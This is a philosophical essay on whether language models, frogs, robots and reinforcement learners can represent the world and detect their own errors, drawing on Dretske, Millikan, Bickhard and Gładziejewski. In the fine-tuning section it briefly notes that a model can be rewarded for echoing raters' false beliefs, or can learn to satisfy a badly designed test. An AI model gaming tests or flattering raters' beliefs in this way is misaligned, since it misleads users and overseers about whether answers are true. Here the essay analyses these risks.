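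Language models make the case less fanciful. A trained model is a file of weights, and a random number generator could in principle produce the same file. The resulting model would give the same answers, but if functions come from training, its activations would have no functions. The activations of an ordinary copy would have them, because developers copy a model for how well it works. Some critics object that even a trained system cannot consult its history. That could keep the system from detecting its errors, but it could still make them.

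### Whether training counts as selection

A language model fits Dretske's description of learning better than a thermostat does. An activation corresponds to the jay's visual state, and the weights on the connections leading out of it determine how it affects the output. The training program set those weights by reducing the loss, without an engineer choosing them based on what the activation indicated.

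*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training also meets the selection condition of teleosemantics. Natural selection, however, works on random mutations, which arise whether or not they help, and the helpful ones leave more copies. *Gradient descent*, which adjusts each weight to lower the loss, instead calculates which changes will help, usually on a single network with no rivals.

How much this matters depends on what the random variation was needed for. To have a function, the central requirement is that a thing be there because of what it does. Gradient descent seems to meet this requirement, since each weight changes according to its effect on the loss. If an activation helps to predict the next word and its outgoing weight shrinks, the loss goes up and later steps tend to restore the weight. Training doesn't preserve an activation in this way if it never affects the output. Such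 an activation would gain no function from training, however well a probe could read it, just as a heart's thumping has no function. On Shea's theory, learning can also produce functions without selection.

A more serious difference is what the two processes respond to. A calf that follows the wrong animal goes hungry, regardless of what people have written about cows. Gradient descent responds only to the loss, which during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, compares the model's output with a text.

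### A myth in nine texts out of ten

According to a popular myth, an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Suppose that ten training texts discuss this in the same words, except that nine of them call the wall "visible" and one calls it "invisible". Suppose also that the model considers only these two continuations, and that nothing else in the texts helps it to tell which is coming. If it gives the myth a probability of *m*, its average loss over the ten texts is

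expected loss = −0.9 ln *m* − 0.1 ln(1 − *m*)

The results are in *nats*, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

| Probability given to "visible" | Probability given to "invisible" | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.083 |

The truthful model in the last row has more than six times the loss of the model that gives the myth a probability of 0.9. It is therefore worse by the pretraining target, and gradient descent would move it towards the myth.

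Pretraining here favours matching the proportion of texts that say each thing, so the target is not exactly the myth either. The best probability for "visible" is 0.9, and a model that gives it 0.99 does worse. By this standard, a model that gives the myth 0.9 has made no error, even though it will usually output something false.

Pretraining differs from the case of the nervous prey animal. The animal's alarm was still for predators despite nine false alarms, because the one real predator had much larger consequences. In pretraining, a true text has no larger consequences than a false one, so nine false texts influence the model more than one true text does.

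Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that predicting text can sometimes give a state the function of tracking the world. They require that the state carry information about something in the world, and that a process such as evolution or training selected the state because it carries that information. A model trained on text can get such information indirectly, through people who saw or measured the things they wrote about. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

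To show how pretraining could meet the second condition, they distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it performs by doing so. People can express a single fact in a huge number of ways. A model could memorise the wordings one by one, but it would need far less capacity if it kept track of the fact and predicted the wordings from that. Pretraining should therefore favour states that track the facts.

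*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT as its main example. Li and colleagues trained this language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". A probe could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then altered the activations so that they represented one of the opponent's pieces as the current player's. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using the information that the probes had found. The paper also cites evidence that the model relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

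The argument works well for Othello because the position on the board determines which moves the players can make next. If a scorer wrote down the wrong square, the later moves would still come from the real game, and a model that worked out the real position would predict them better than one that relied on the record. In the Great Wall example, however, what the nine texts say depends on what their writers believed, not on what can be seen from the Moon. If pretraining favours states that track whatever produced the text, it will favour tracking the board in Othello and people's opinions about the Great Wall. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pretraining probably gives states the function of tracking the world only in limited domains, and games are an unusually favourable domain because their rules are strict.

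Clues about the source of a text would help the model predict it, but they would not settle what a state in the model is supposed to represent. Suppose the one true text came from an astronomy journal. A model that recognised journals could then predict both versions almost perfectly. Over thousands of topics, a state that tracked the truth might help it predict text, since journals usually print the truth. A state that tracked what journals print would help at least as much, and more wherever the journals were wrong.

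### Maps learned from text

Another proposal starts from the relations among a model's states. A street map represents a city partly because distances between points on the map match distances between places. This is an example of *structural correspondence*, in which the parts of two things can be paired so that relations among the parts of one match relations among the parts of the other. The relations need not be of the same kind. In a rat's brain, certain cells are most active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this pattern to find a short path before the rat sets off.

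Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether language models' activations can represent things in the world by sharing their structure. The proposal is attractive because the relations among a model's activations might match the relations among colours or cities even if the model was trained only on text. Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard scheme that places colours in three dimensions. They found a modest but statistically significant match: words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found a direction in models' activations along which historical events lay roughly in order of date.

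Williams warns that such matches are not enough to establish representation, because structural correspondences are everywhere. The correspondence must also help explain how the system succeeds at some task. A match with the world could be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For example, "violet" and "purple" appear in similar sentences. If a model succeeds by exploiting similarities in how people use the words, its match with the colours themselves may not help explain its success.

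Cases where the text differs from the world would be especially informative. Reno is farther west than Los Angeles, although many people assume the opposite because Los Angeles is on the coast. If a model's activations put Reno to the east, we could call them a faulty map of the United States or an accurate map of what people assume. To choose, we would need to know whether the model succeeded because its activations matched the geography or because they matched people's assumptions. A model trained only to predict text might succeed just as well by matching the assumptions.

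Williams thinks text-trained models might represent the world in this way, and treats this as an empirical question. But it is hard to find the right sort of task, because a model whose inputs and outputs are all text doesn't seem to perform tasks that involve colours or cities.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

In *fine-tuning*, the further training that follows pretraining, developers can change what counts as success. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question by criteria that usually include truthfulness. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

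Suppose, as a simplification, that the answer "invisible" earns a reward of 1 and "visible" earns 0. The model that gives the myth a probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.1, while the truthful model has an expected reward of 0.9. Fine-tuning therefore reverses the ranking from pretraining and pushes the first model towards the truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as their most straightforward argument. If fine-tuning preserves certain states because they help the model give true answers, those states have the function of carrying information about the facts. A model that still calls the wall visible fails at something its training selected it to do, and a state that led to that answer may misrepresent the wall. Like the prey animal, the model doesn't have to be reliable for this to be true.

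They conclude that a system needs neither images nor a body to represent the world, and that having them is not enough. SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break instructions into steps that a robot can carry out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model, so on their view the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. By contrast, training that adjusts a model according to whether a robot moves the right object can select states that track the object.

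They also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a few examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it for the codes of other colours. The examples arguably set a task that the model could fail because of how colours actually are, even though its weights never changed. Any function a state acquired this way would end with the conversation.

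*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from the same theory but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning makes them represent human beliefs rather than the world. It adds that a model can be competent in matters that concern the world without representing it, at least when that competence is understanding.

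The distinction between facts and beliefs matters when people's ratings determine a model's rewards. Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions, rewarding whatever they believe, and they are right about 950 and wrong about 50. A model that always gave the true answer would earn 950 rewards, while a model that always gave the answer they believed would earn 1,000. If the Great Wall question were among the 50, fine-tuning would reinforce the myth.

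This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "believed by the raters" in place of cows and horses. It is worse in one respect, because the model is rewarded for agreeing with the raters' false beliefs. A calf never got milk by following a horse at night, so selection provided a basis for distinguishing the two animals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that human learning has the same weakness. If a teacher rewards only the answers he believes, his pupil still ends up with beliefs about the French Revolution and not about him. But the pupil also uses her beliefs outside the classroom, where false ones can make her actions fail, as they could for the animals she descends from. The fine-tuned model's reward depended only on the rating. The developers may have chosen the raters because they wanted true answers, but a standard based on that choice would come from the developers'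 purposes. Whether such a standard could ever be the model's own is a separate question.

The challenge is therefore strongest where raters answer from memory, and weaker where the facts have more influence on the reward. Raters who look things up will catch some of their own mistakes. When a program runs a model's code and checks the result, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's belief that the code works, although the model may still learn to satisfy a badly designed test.

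Even if fine-tuning selects for truth, it may not determine which internal states are supposed to track truth. A model could keep a state from pretraining that tracks what most people say about the Great Wall, and acquire another that tracks whether the wall is visible. The first would be useful for answering questions about popular beliefs. If the model's later layers used the first state instead of the second, and the model therefore told someone that the wall was visible, both states might be correct and the mistake would lie in how the model used them.

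It is also unclear how far a function extends beyond the cases that produced it. Developers may have fine-tuned a model on thousands of medical and historical questions without asking about the Great Wall. That training could have given the model the function of answering truthfully on all subjects, or only on the kinds of subject the raters saw. Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute this function to models only in domains where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy, but the rewards alone do not determine where such a domain ends.

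Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts at all. For instance, a state might track a mixture of what is true, what experts tend to write and what raters find convincing. If training rewarded that mixture, the state could be correct by the standard that training established even when the resulting sentence was false.

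## Asking whether the system could detect the error itself

Training sets a standard for a model and changes its weights, but it leaves no record of that standard for the model to consult. Evolution puts a frog in the same position. If a frog snaps at a pebble, then on a theory like Millikan's, its evolutionary history makes this a mistake. A biologist who knows that history and can see the pebble can work out that the frog's visual state is wrong. Bickhard, who uses this example, doubts that the frog could. It knows nothing about how its visual states evolved, so it can't compare that history with what it is snapping at.

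### From the frog to a general argument

Bickhard concludes that such theories explain error only from an observer's point of view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a system has original meaning, its representations must be true or false for the system itself.
2. A representation can be true for a system only if it could also be false for that system.
3. It can be false for the system only if the system could, at least potentially, detect that it is false.
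4. No system can compare its present state with its history of selection or learning, or with whatever actually caused the state.
5. Theories that define error by such a comparison therefore describe error for an observer, and leave out representation for the system.

Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, gives two reasons why the comparison is impossible. The frog would need access to what its state is supposed to represent, which on Millikan's theory depends on events that ended before the frog hatched. It would also need to find out what is in front of it without relying on the state it is trying to check. The second reason is an old sceptical argument that nobody can discover that her beliefs are false, because nobody can step outside her own mind to compare them with the world. Bickhard rejects the sceptic's conclusion because animals and people do learn from their errors. He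 thinks a theory of representation must be mistaken if it makes detecting errors impossible.

Bickhard makes the same objection to Fodor's theory, which doesn't mention history. Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem was that horses trigger a "cow" state only because cows do, whereas cows would still trigger it if horses never did. This dependence is what makes the horse cases mistakes. But a calf can't inspect the dependence any more than a frog can inspect its ancestry. Bickhard adds that the same pattern occurs where nothing represents anything. A poison molecule may disrupt a cell only because it mimics one of the body's chemical signals, which would work just as well if the poison didn't exist. That doesn't mean the cell has mistaken the poison for the signal.

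### False beliefs that nobody notices

The argument is weakest where it moves from a belief being false to the error being detectable. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who is waiting for the 9:05 bus. The bus company cancelled the service the day before, and the stop is a bare pole with no timetable. They use the case to show that a false belief can explain why a sensible person fails to get what she wants. It also shows that someone can be wrong without detecting it. At 9:00 Alice is already wrong and doesn't suspect it. If a friend drives past at 9:04 and offers her a lift, she may never find out that she was wrong. The cancellation makes her belief false, but she would need something like an empty road at 9:30 to notice.

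Bickhard could answer that an error need only be *potentially* detectable, and that Alice could have kept waiting or phoned the company. If "potentially" covers whatever a system could detect after someone had altered it, the requirement is trivial, because even the thermostat beside the lamp could detect its misreading once an engineer had fitted a second sensor. If it covers only what the system could detect as it is, some plain errors won't count. For example, if one person believes, for no good reason, that Napoleon had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and another believes he had an odd number, one of them is wrong even though neither will ever find out.

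In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard later makes a more modest demand, that an agent be able to detect error in its own representations "however fallibly and occasionally". The agent doesn't have to be able to detect every error it makes. Both people meet this demand because they can discover that they have miscounted coins or sheep, and one of them can still be wrong about Napoleon.

The frog example is not enough to support even the modest demand. Bickhard argues that because the frog cannot make the comparison, its error exists only for an observer. But observers can discover facts without creating them. A dinosaur with a blocked artery had a failing heart millions of years before any biologists existed. If teleosemantics is right about hearts and visual states, the frog's mistake is a fact of the same kind. Bickhard also denies that history can fix functions, but that is a separate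 dispute about where standards come from.

Original meaning requires a standard that applies regardless of what observers think. It doesn't obviously require that the system be able to tell whether it has met that standard. Bickhard's phrase "for the system" covers both the standard and the ability to tell whether it has been met, and his argument works only if a system can't have the first without the second.

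The ability to detect an error may still be evidence of what a state is about. Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor's comparison of the frog with Macbeth, who sometimes startles at the mere appearance of a dagger but can recover from the mistake. On their reading, Fodor takes this ability as evidence that the content is part of Macbeth's psychology. If a frog always treats flies and air-gun pellets alike, we have less reason to say that its state is about flies rather than about small, dark, moving things.

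### Learning from mistakes

Bickhard also supports his demand by arguing that an animal could not use an error to guide what it does or to learn if nothing in it could register that a representation was wrong. He says that any apparent learning without this capacity is "pre-formed or pre-designed".

Neural networks are an awkward case for this claim. They learn from errors in their output, but the training program computes the loss. If the system is the network alone, it learns without detecting any error. If the system includes the training program, it detects a mismatch between the output and a text, and in the Great Wall example that mismatch would lead it to "correct" a model whose output was true. Either way, the network doesn't learn by detecting that something it represented was false. Bickhard could call such learning pre-designed because developers chose the target, but they didn't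 choose the weights or the internal states the network would use to reach it.

Bickhard also objects to Dretske's account of learning, on which the jay's visual state came to control its behaviour because the state indicated monarchs. He argues that this "because" can't be causal, since the jay has no access to the correlation between its state and monarchs. However, a correlation can affect an animal that knows nothing about it. If the state had occurred with a harmless butterfly instead, the jay would not have become ill, and its brain would not have changed as it did.

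So a system can sometimes learn from failure without detecting that it has misrepresented anything. Bielecka and Miłkowski similarly accept that some control systems adapt through simple negative feedback, which need not be sensitive to what their internal models represent. For example, a calf that gets no milk might become less inclined to follow anything, without registering whether it had followed a horse or a dry cow. Bielecka and Miłkowski think more complex systems also check whether a model is consistent with several sources of feedback, and so respond to the model's accuracy and not just to the failure.

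### Checking one state against another

Krystyna Bielecka (2019), in *I err, therefore I think*, works within teleosemantics but adds that a system has access to whether a representation is adequate as long as it can detect inconsistency in its information. This avoids the sceptic's difficulty, because the system only has to compare its states with each other, not with reality.

In *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?"), his commentary on her book, Gładziejewski (2020) illustrates the theory with a frog that has caught a bumblebee. The frog's eyes produced a state representing a fly, but touch receptors on its tongue produce one representing a bumblebee. The frog rejects the state it estimates to be less reliable, in this case the visual one.

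Gładziejewski wants to extend the theory from pairs of states to whole networks of them, using a measure of coherence from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Some states support each other and some conflict. The system accepts some of its states and rejects the rest. It scores a point for each supporting pair that it treats alike, by accepting both or rejecting both, and a point for each conflicting pair of which it accepts exactly one. (In the full version, some pairs count for more than others.) Suppose the frog also has a state for being stung, which supports "bumblebee" and conflicts with "fly". Four of its options are:

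| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fly, bumblebee, sting | none | 1 |
| fly, sting | bumblebee | 1 |
| bumblebee, sting | fly | 3 |
| fly | bumblebee, sting | 3 |

The scores penalize accepting everything, but the frog scores equally well whether it trusts its eyes or its tongue. The same would happen with any set of states. If a system swaps everything it accepts with everything it rejects, it still treats the same pairs alike and the same pairs differently, so its score doesn't change. Incoherence can therefore show that something is wrong without showing what it is.

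Gładziejewski notes that philosophers often deal with rival coherent systems by giving some states a standing that doesn't come from coherence. Bielecka's estimates of reliability give some of the frog's states this standing, but the estimates themselves need a source. If evolution made the frog favour touch over sight, the frog relies on a ranking it may have no way to check.

Two states can also agree and both be false. Suppose the thermostat has a second sensor. If the room is at *T* degrees and the sensors read *a* and *b* degrees too high, then

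difference between readings = (*T* + *a*) − (*T* + *b*) = *a* − *b*

Subtracting one sensor's reading from the other cancels out the room temperature. If only the first sensor has a lamp beside it, the difference is 3, as before. If someone puts an identical lamp beside the second sensor, both will read 20 in a room at 17, and the difference will be 0 although both readings are wrong. A third sensor with no lamp beside it would read 17, but a thermostat that used the majority reading would discard the only correct one.

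Checks like these work best when the states are unlikely to go wrong together. A frog's eyes and tongue respond to different properties of an insect, so whatever fools one may not fool the other. Two sensors of the same make on the same wall give much weaker protection.

Gładziejewski considers possible counterexamples from research on perception, movement, memory and cognitive dissonance, in which a properly working mind seems to produce falsehoods because it seeks coherence. He argues that these falsehoods are either by-products of a mechanism's limits or produced by a mechanism whose function isn't to be accurate. His argument may justify seeking coherence as a general policy, but coherence still doesn't help the thermostat detect its error when both its sensors have lamps beside them.

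### Patterns that the world can contradict

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) make error detection part of what it is for a state to represent something. On their view, a state is supposed to indicate something for a system to the extent that the system can detect when it has applied the state wrongly. For example, someone who mistakes a rope for a snake assumes that it is a scaly animal that could move and bite. She can later discover her mistake by finding that the rope has none of these properties.

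They simulated a small network that identifies salt and sugar by patterns in its memory. For salt, one pattern connects looking with white and another connects tasting with salty. The network might mistake sugar for salt and then correct itself like this:

1. It looks at some white grains, which completes the first pattern, and it infers that they are salt.
2. It tastes them. The state for salt now predicts a salty taste.
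3. No salty taste occurs, so an error unit responds to what is missing. A different kind of error unit responds to anything present that salt doesn't predict, such as sweetness.
4. The error units suppress the state for salt.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think a *feed-forward* network, which passes an input through its layers once, can't make mistakes of this kind. They say that if it labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old", it has correctly indicated wrinkles and is not mistaken from its own perspective. Bickhard similarly argues that networks that learn to sort patterns don't represent anything beyond their inputs, so they can't detect that they are wrong about it.

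These verdicts show at most that such a network can't detect its mistake. If training selected a state because it tracked people's ages, then under teleosemantics "old" would be an error whether or not the network could detect it. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which could in principle respond to a mistake in its own earlier output.

Tying what a state represents to the errors a system can detect also brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose the white grains are a salt substitute that looks and tastes exactly like salt. The network checks both appearance and taste and detects no error. We would ordinarily say that it had mistaken the substitute for salt. But if its state can represent only distinctions the network can detect, the state represents "salt or anything that looks and tastes like it", and there is no mistake. An engineer could add a chemical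 test that distinguishes the two. That test ought to reveal that the network had been wrong all along, but on this view it would change what the state represents.

### Who checks the detector

Requiring that a system be able to detect errors in its representations may also lead to a regress. Suppose a detector in the frog classifies the frog's visual state as wrong. If that classification is a representation, it too can be wrong, and the frog must be able to detect that error. It would then need a second detector to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end.

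Bickhard denies that the detector has to represent anything. He thinks representation begins with a system's indications of what its own interactions will lead to. The system either enters the internal state it indicated or it doesn't, and either outcome can influence what happens next without a state that stands for "error". Bielecka's answer is similar. As Gładziejewski reports it, the system only needs to be disposed to react appropriately to its errors.

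This stops the regress, but it makes error detection harder to tell from other processes. When the state from the frog's tongue suppresses the one from its eyes, we could say that the frog has corrected a mistake, or just that one state has switched another off. It counts as detection only if the mechanism is supposed to act when the visual state is wrong, and the mechanism can't supply that standard by itself. Bielecka relies on teleosemantics for the standard. Piekarski (2020), in *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego*, argues that teleosemantics has trouble with the attribution of functions and the role of the observer, though he thinks her theory can survive with additions. Bickhard's original complaint therefore applies to the detector as well.

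Detecting an error requires a mechanism that responds when something is wrong, whatever made the mechanism that way. Bickhard was right that no frog can compare its present state with its evolutionary past, but a frog doesn't have to consult the history that gave its detector a function to detect an error. Similarly, a reader can notice that she has misread a word without knowing how she acquired the ability.

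It is reasonable to require that a system be able to detect its errors if the claim is that they can matter to its own operation and not only to someone who studies it. For a given kind of representation, this means that something in the system must respond more often when the representation is wrong than when it is right, and that this response must be able to affect what the system does next. A system can still make errors it cannot detect, and it can probably represent things without being able to detect its errors at all.

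Suppose a frog uses feedback from its tongue to reject 30 out of 100 mistaken "fly" states and 5 out of 100 correct ones. It misses most of its errors and spits out some good flies, but it meets the condition because it rejects mistaken states more often than correct ones. It would not meet the condition if it rejected 30 of each. An experimenter must also compare mistaken and correct states in the same light. Otherwise, a frog that hesitates at dusk, when it makes more mistakes, would hesitate more often over mistaken states than correct ones without detecting any error.

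## Testing expectations by acting

A frog that snaps at a pellet and then spits it out has discovered by acting a mistake it did not detect by sight. Bickhard thinks representation begins with actions like this. On his account, called *interactive representation*, a system represents its surroundings by indicating which interactions are possible there and which internal state each should end in. Such an indication can be wrong, and the system can find this out by trying the interaction.

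### From indication to outcome

Simple organisms can manage without indications. Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, gives the example of a bacterium that tumbles when it finds itself swimming towards less sugar. The drop in sugar triggers the tumble, and there is nothing to choose. A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. It needs some way to keep several actions available without starting any of them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

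1. The system points to the interactions that are available. A pointer works like the address of a subroutine in a computer program, which lets the program start the subroutine without describing it.
2. For each interaction, the system points to the internal state it should end in.
3. The system selects an interaction on the basis of these outcomes.
4. It runs the interaction.
5. It either enters the indicated state or doesn't, and this can affect what it does next.

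The outcomes have to be internal. If the frog had to indicate "a fly in my stomach", it would need a state that already represented flies, and the account would assume the representation it is meant to explain. The frog can enter or fail to enter a state of its own nervous system without anything in the frog representing that state.

The indication is still about the world, but only implicitly. Flicking the tongue ends in the right state only if something edible is close enough and nothing blocks the way. The frog takes these conditions for granted without listing them, much as someone sitting down assumes the chair will hold her. Bickhard calls the conditions presuppositions and treats them as the content of the indication. He accepts the odd-sounding consequence that a frog represents opportunities for tongue-flicking and eating rather than flies.

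More familiar representations are supposed to grow out of webs of such indications. A child can look at a toy block from several sides, drop it or chew it, and each of these possibilities leads to the others. The web survives if she puts the block in a toy box, since she can open the box again, but not if someone burns the block. Bickhard suggests that representing an object is, at its simplest, having a stable web of this kind. He says this sketch needs much development, so the account is more secure for frogs than for people's beliefs about history.

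### A robot and a heavy box

Suppose a robot has two ways of getting past a box in a corridor. "Push" should end in internal state A, which the robot enters when its wheels have made five full turns with its bumper pressed. "Go round" should end in another state. The robot stores a number for how reliably each action ends in its expected state, 0.9 for pushing and 0.8 for going round, and selects the action with the higher number.

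So the robot pushes. The box is full of books, the wheels stall, and the robot ends in state B instead of A. It then revises the reliability of "push" with a simple rule:

new reliability = old reliability + learning rate × (result − old reliability)

The result is 1 if the robot reached A and 0 if it didn't. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new reliability is

0.9 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.72

Since 0.72 is lower than 0.8, the robot will go round the next box. Nobody had to tell it that the push had failed, and it has no internal state that stands for the box's weight.

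The failure shows that some presupposition was false, but not which one. The box may have been too heavy, the carpet too thick or the battery too low. In each case the robot ends in B and the reliability falls to 0.72. If the battery was the problem, the robot will now avoid light boxes that it could push after recharging. The robot would have to vary one thing at a time to find the cause, for instance by pushing an empty box at the same battery level.

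If one push fails, the expectation that it would end in A was false, but the estimate that pushes end in A with probability 0.9 may still have been right. If pushing really works nine times out of ten, it should fail one time in ten. A success raises the estimate by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 0.18, so at that success rate the average change is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.

The robot would not detect some failures. On a wet floor, its wheels might spin five times against a box that doesn't move. The robot would end in A, and the reliability of "push" would rise to 0.92. An onlooker would say the robot was wrong about the box, but on Bickhard's account the indication was correct, because it concerned only whether pushing would lead to A. He grants that an interactive representation doesn't uniquely specify what it represents, and counts this as a strength.

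That may be a fair description of frogs and simple robots, but it makes errors easy to detect partly because the system it describes has so little to be wrong about. The robot can detect that an action has led to the wrong internal state, but it can learn about the boxes from this only to the extent that its internal states follow what happens to the boxes.

### Whether guiding action is enough

In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski argues that guiding action is too weak a condition for representation. In the paper's example, three people have to cross a city that none of them knows. The first follows a local, the second follows a trail of red balls, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but only the person with the map is using a representation of the city.

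A map guides people by corresponding to the streets. If half the streets on it were in the wrong place, people using it would get lost more often. Gładziejewski therefore proposes that a representation must guide action, and that how well it does so must depend on its structural similarity to what it represents.

Gładziejewski borrows his test from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks whether a state does a job that we can recognise as representing. A gun's firing pin reliably responds to the trigger, and that is what it is for, but saying that it represents the trigger being pulled explains nothing more. Gładziejewski thinks the same is true of interactive indications. If the content of an indication is just the set of conditions in which an action would succeed, we can describe the action and those conditions without mentioning representation.

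Gładziejewski also offers a counterexample to the interactive account. In 2003 Randall Beer reported on a simulated agent, controlled by a small neural network, that he had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving left and right. Beer found no internal states that systematically and exclusively tracked either shape, and concluded that the agent has no representations. But patterns of activity that lead to catching seem to compete with patterns that lead to avoiding until the agent commits to one action, which can then fail. Gładziejewski argues that the interactive account would have to count these patterns as representations.

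Bickhard would accept this, since he says that any model of how an agent selects its interactions includes at least primitive representation, whatever its creators call it. An interactivist can add that Ramsey's test begs the question, because its standard comes from things like maps, which represent by corresponding to something, and indications fail it for not working like maps. Interactivists also reject all correspondence theories, arguing that a system can't check the correspondence.

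The complaint about Ramsey's test seems fair, since what looks like a representation depends on which examples we begin with, but it doesn't answer the worry that talk of representation adds nothing. Gładziejewski doesn't think that detecting failure answers it either. He imagines two robots that have no representations but can sense when their actions are failing. One uses this feedback to adjust its current movement, and the other uses it to change its network's weights for later. He sees no reason why this feedback should make either robot start to represent anything. He would say that they detect practical errors. Similarly, the person following the local may notice that she hasn't arrived, but that doesn't mean a map was wrong.

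Correspondence could let the corridor robot draw several new predictions from one failure and test those as well. Suppose we replaced its list of reliabilities with a model of the box, including an estimated weight of 10 kilograms, and the robot used the model to work out what would happen if it pushed, pulled or lifted. After a failed push, it could raise the estimate to 40 kilograms, and it would then expect pulling and lifting to fail too. If the battery had been the problem, a successful lift after recharging would show that the new estimate was wrong.

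This is a good reason to want correspondence in a robot, but a weaker reason to say that the original robot made only a practical error. That robot stored an indication that pushing would end in A, used it to choose, and ended in B. Even without a map of the corridor, the robot had a false indication of what would happen next.

The two sides are closer on how a system can detect an error. Gładziejewski's example of a representation is the *emulator*, an internal model of the body that the philosopher Rick Grush says the brain uses to control movement. The brain continually compares the emulator's results with sensory feedback, and Gładziejewski thinks that finding a discrepancy may count as detecting a genuine representational error. Stojanov and Bickhard (2004), in *Representation*, ask how emulators could be subject to norms at all. A structural match can be better or worse, but something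 more is needed to make a poor match a mistake.

### Networks that sort, and networks that predict

Bickhard doesn't limit representation to living things, and he says robots and animals face the same problem of choosing what to do. But he denies that an image classifier represents anything for itself just by sorting wolves from dogs.

This is because he distinguishes *contact*, meaning what a state in fact responds to, from content. Some of a frog's visual cells have contact with flies. Their activity matters to the frog because it sets up an indication that flicking its tongue will end in eating, and this indication has content. Printing "wolf" doesn't set up an expectation about anything the classifier might do.

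The classifier could represent as part of a larger system. If a robot used the label "wolf" to indicate that approaching would end in damage, the classifier would do the same job as the frog's visual cells. Bickhard says that interactive systems need detectors of this kind. His verdict therefore depends on what a network is connected to, so a neural network can be part of a system that represents. One controls Beer's agent, which does represent by Bickhard's standard.

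A language model in pretraining is a harder case, because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens before the training program supplies the actual one. This looks more like an expectation than a classifier's label does, and the actual token can be one the model gave a low probability. However, the model doesn't choose between interactions, and its prediction doesn't affect the next token, because the passage already exists. If prediction without action is enough for an error, the training loss is the obvious place to look for it.

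### Who has the training loss

In the earlier example, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, so the loss was 1.39. No unit in the network receives this number. The training program calculates how the loss would change with the score used to compute each token's probability. For the correct token, the slope is *p* − 1, which is −0.75 here, so its score should go up. For any other token, the slope is the probability the model gave it. If "Lyon" had a probability of 0.5, its slope would be 0.5 and its score should go down. The program traces these slopes back through the layers and uses them to adjust each weight.

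The network itself learns without detecting an error, much as a crooked bone is straightened because a doctor saw the problem on an X-ray.

On the other hand, the processes that change the connections in an animal's brain are part of the animal. If we say that an animal detects an error when those processes respond to one, it seems arbitrary not to say the same of a network together with its training program. The corridor robot runs its own rule for changing 0.9 to 0.72. If an engineer moved that rule to a computer in the next room, linked to the robot by radio, we would hardly conclude that the robot had lost the ability to detect its failures.

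So it matters whether the comparison still helps guide the system when it acts, but not much where the comparison takes place. During pretraining, the comparison guides the network and the training program together, so the training loss is an error for that combined system, though only about which token came next. It normally isn't an error for a released chatbot answering someone's question, because no program computes a loss any more.

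### What a reward prediction error is about

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a number called a *reward*. Many such programs also store a *value* for each situation, which estimates all the reward still to come and counts later rewards for less. After each action, the program can compare the value it started with against what it has since received and now expects. The result is a *temporal-difference error*, or reward prediction error:

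error = reward + discount × next value − current value

Suppose the corridor robot learns this way. It is in a situation with a value of 5, moves forward, receives no reward and arrives in a situation with a value of 4. If the discount is 0.9, then

error = 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4

With a learning rate of 0.2, the program lowers the first value from 5 to 5 + 0.2 × (−1.4) = 4.72.

The error of −1.4 doesn't prove that 5 was too high, because the program has compared one estimate with another, and either could be wrong. Suppose the value of the next situation should have been 6 instead of 4. The first value should then have been 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the program has lowered a value that was already too low. Later rewards may correct the 4 and, through it, the first value.

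Both values could also be right. If moving forward earns a reward of 2.8 half the time and nothing the other half, the error is 2.8 + 3.6 − 5 = 1.4 with the reward and 0 + 3.6 − 5 = −1.4 without it. These errors average to zero, so 5 is the right value.

The error is about reward, not corridors or boxes. A locked door or a low battery could produce the same error of −1.4. If a designer halves the reward for deliveries, a run of negative errors will follow even if the corridor is unchanged and the robot's sensors are working perfectly. According to an online text from LIRIS, a computer-science laboratory in Lyon, the designer programs the reward in simulated environments, so the agent appears to an observer to be motivated to reach a goal that the experimenter defined.

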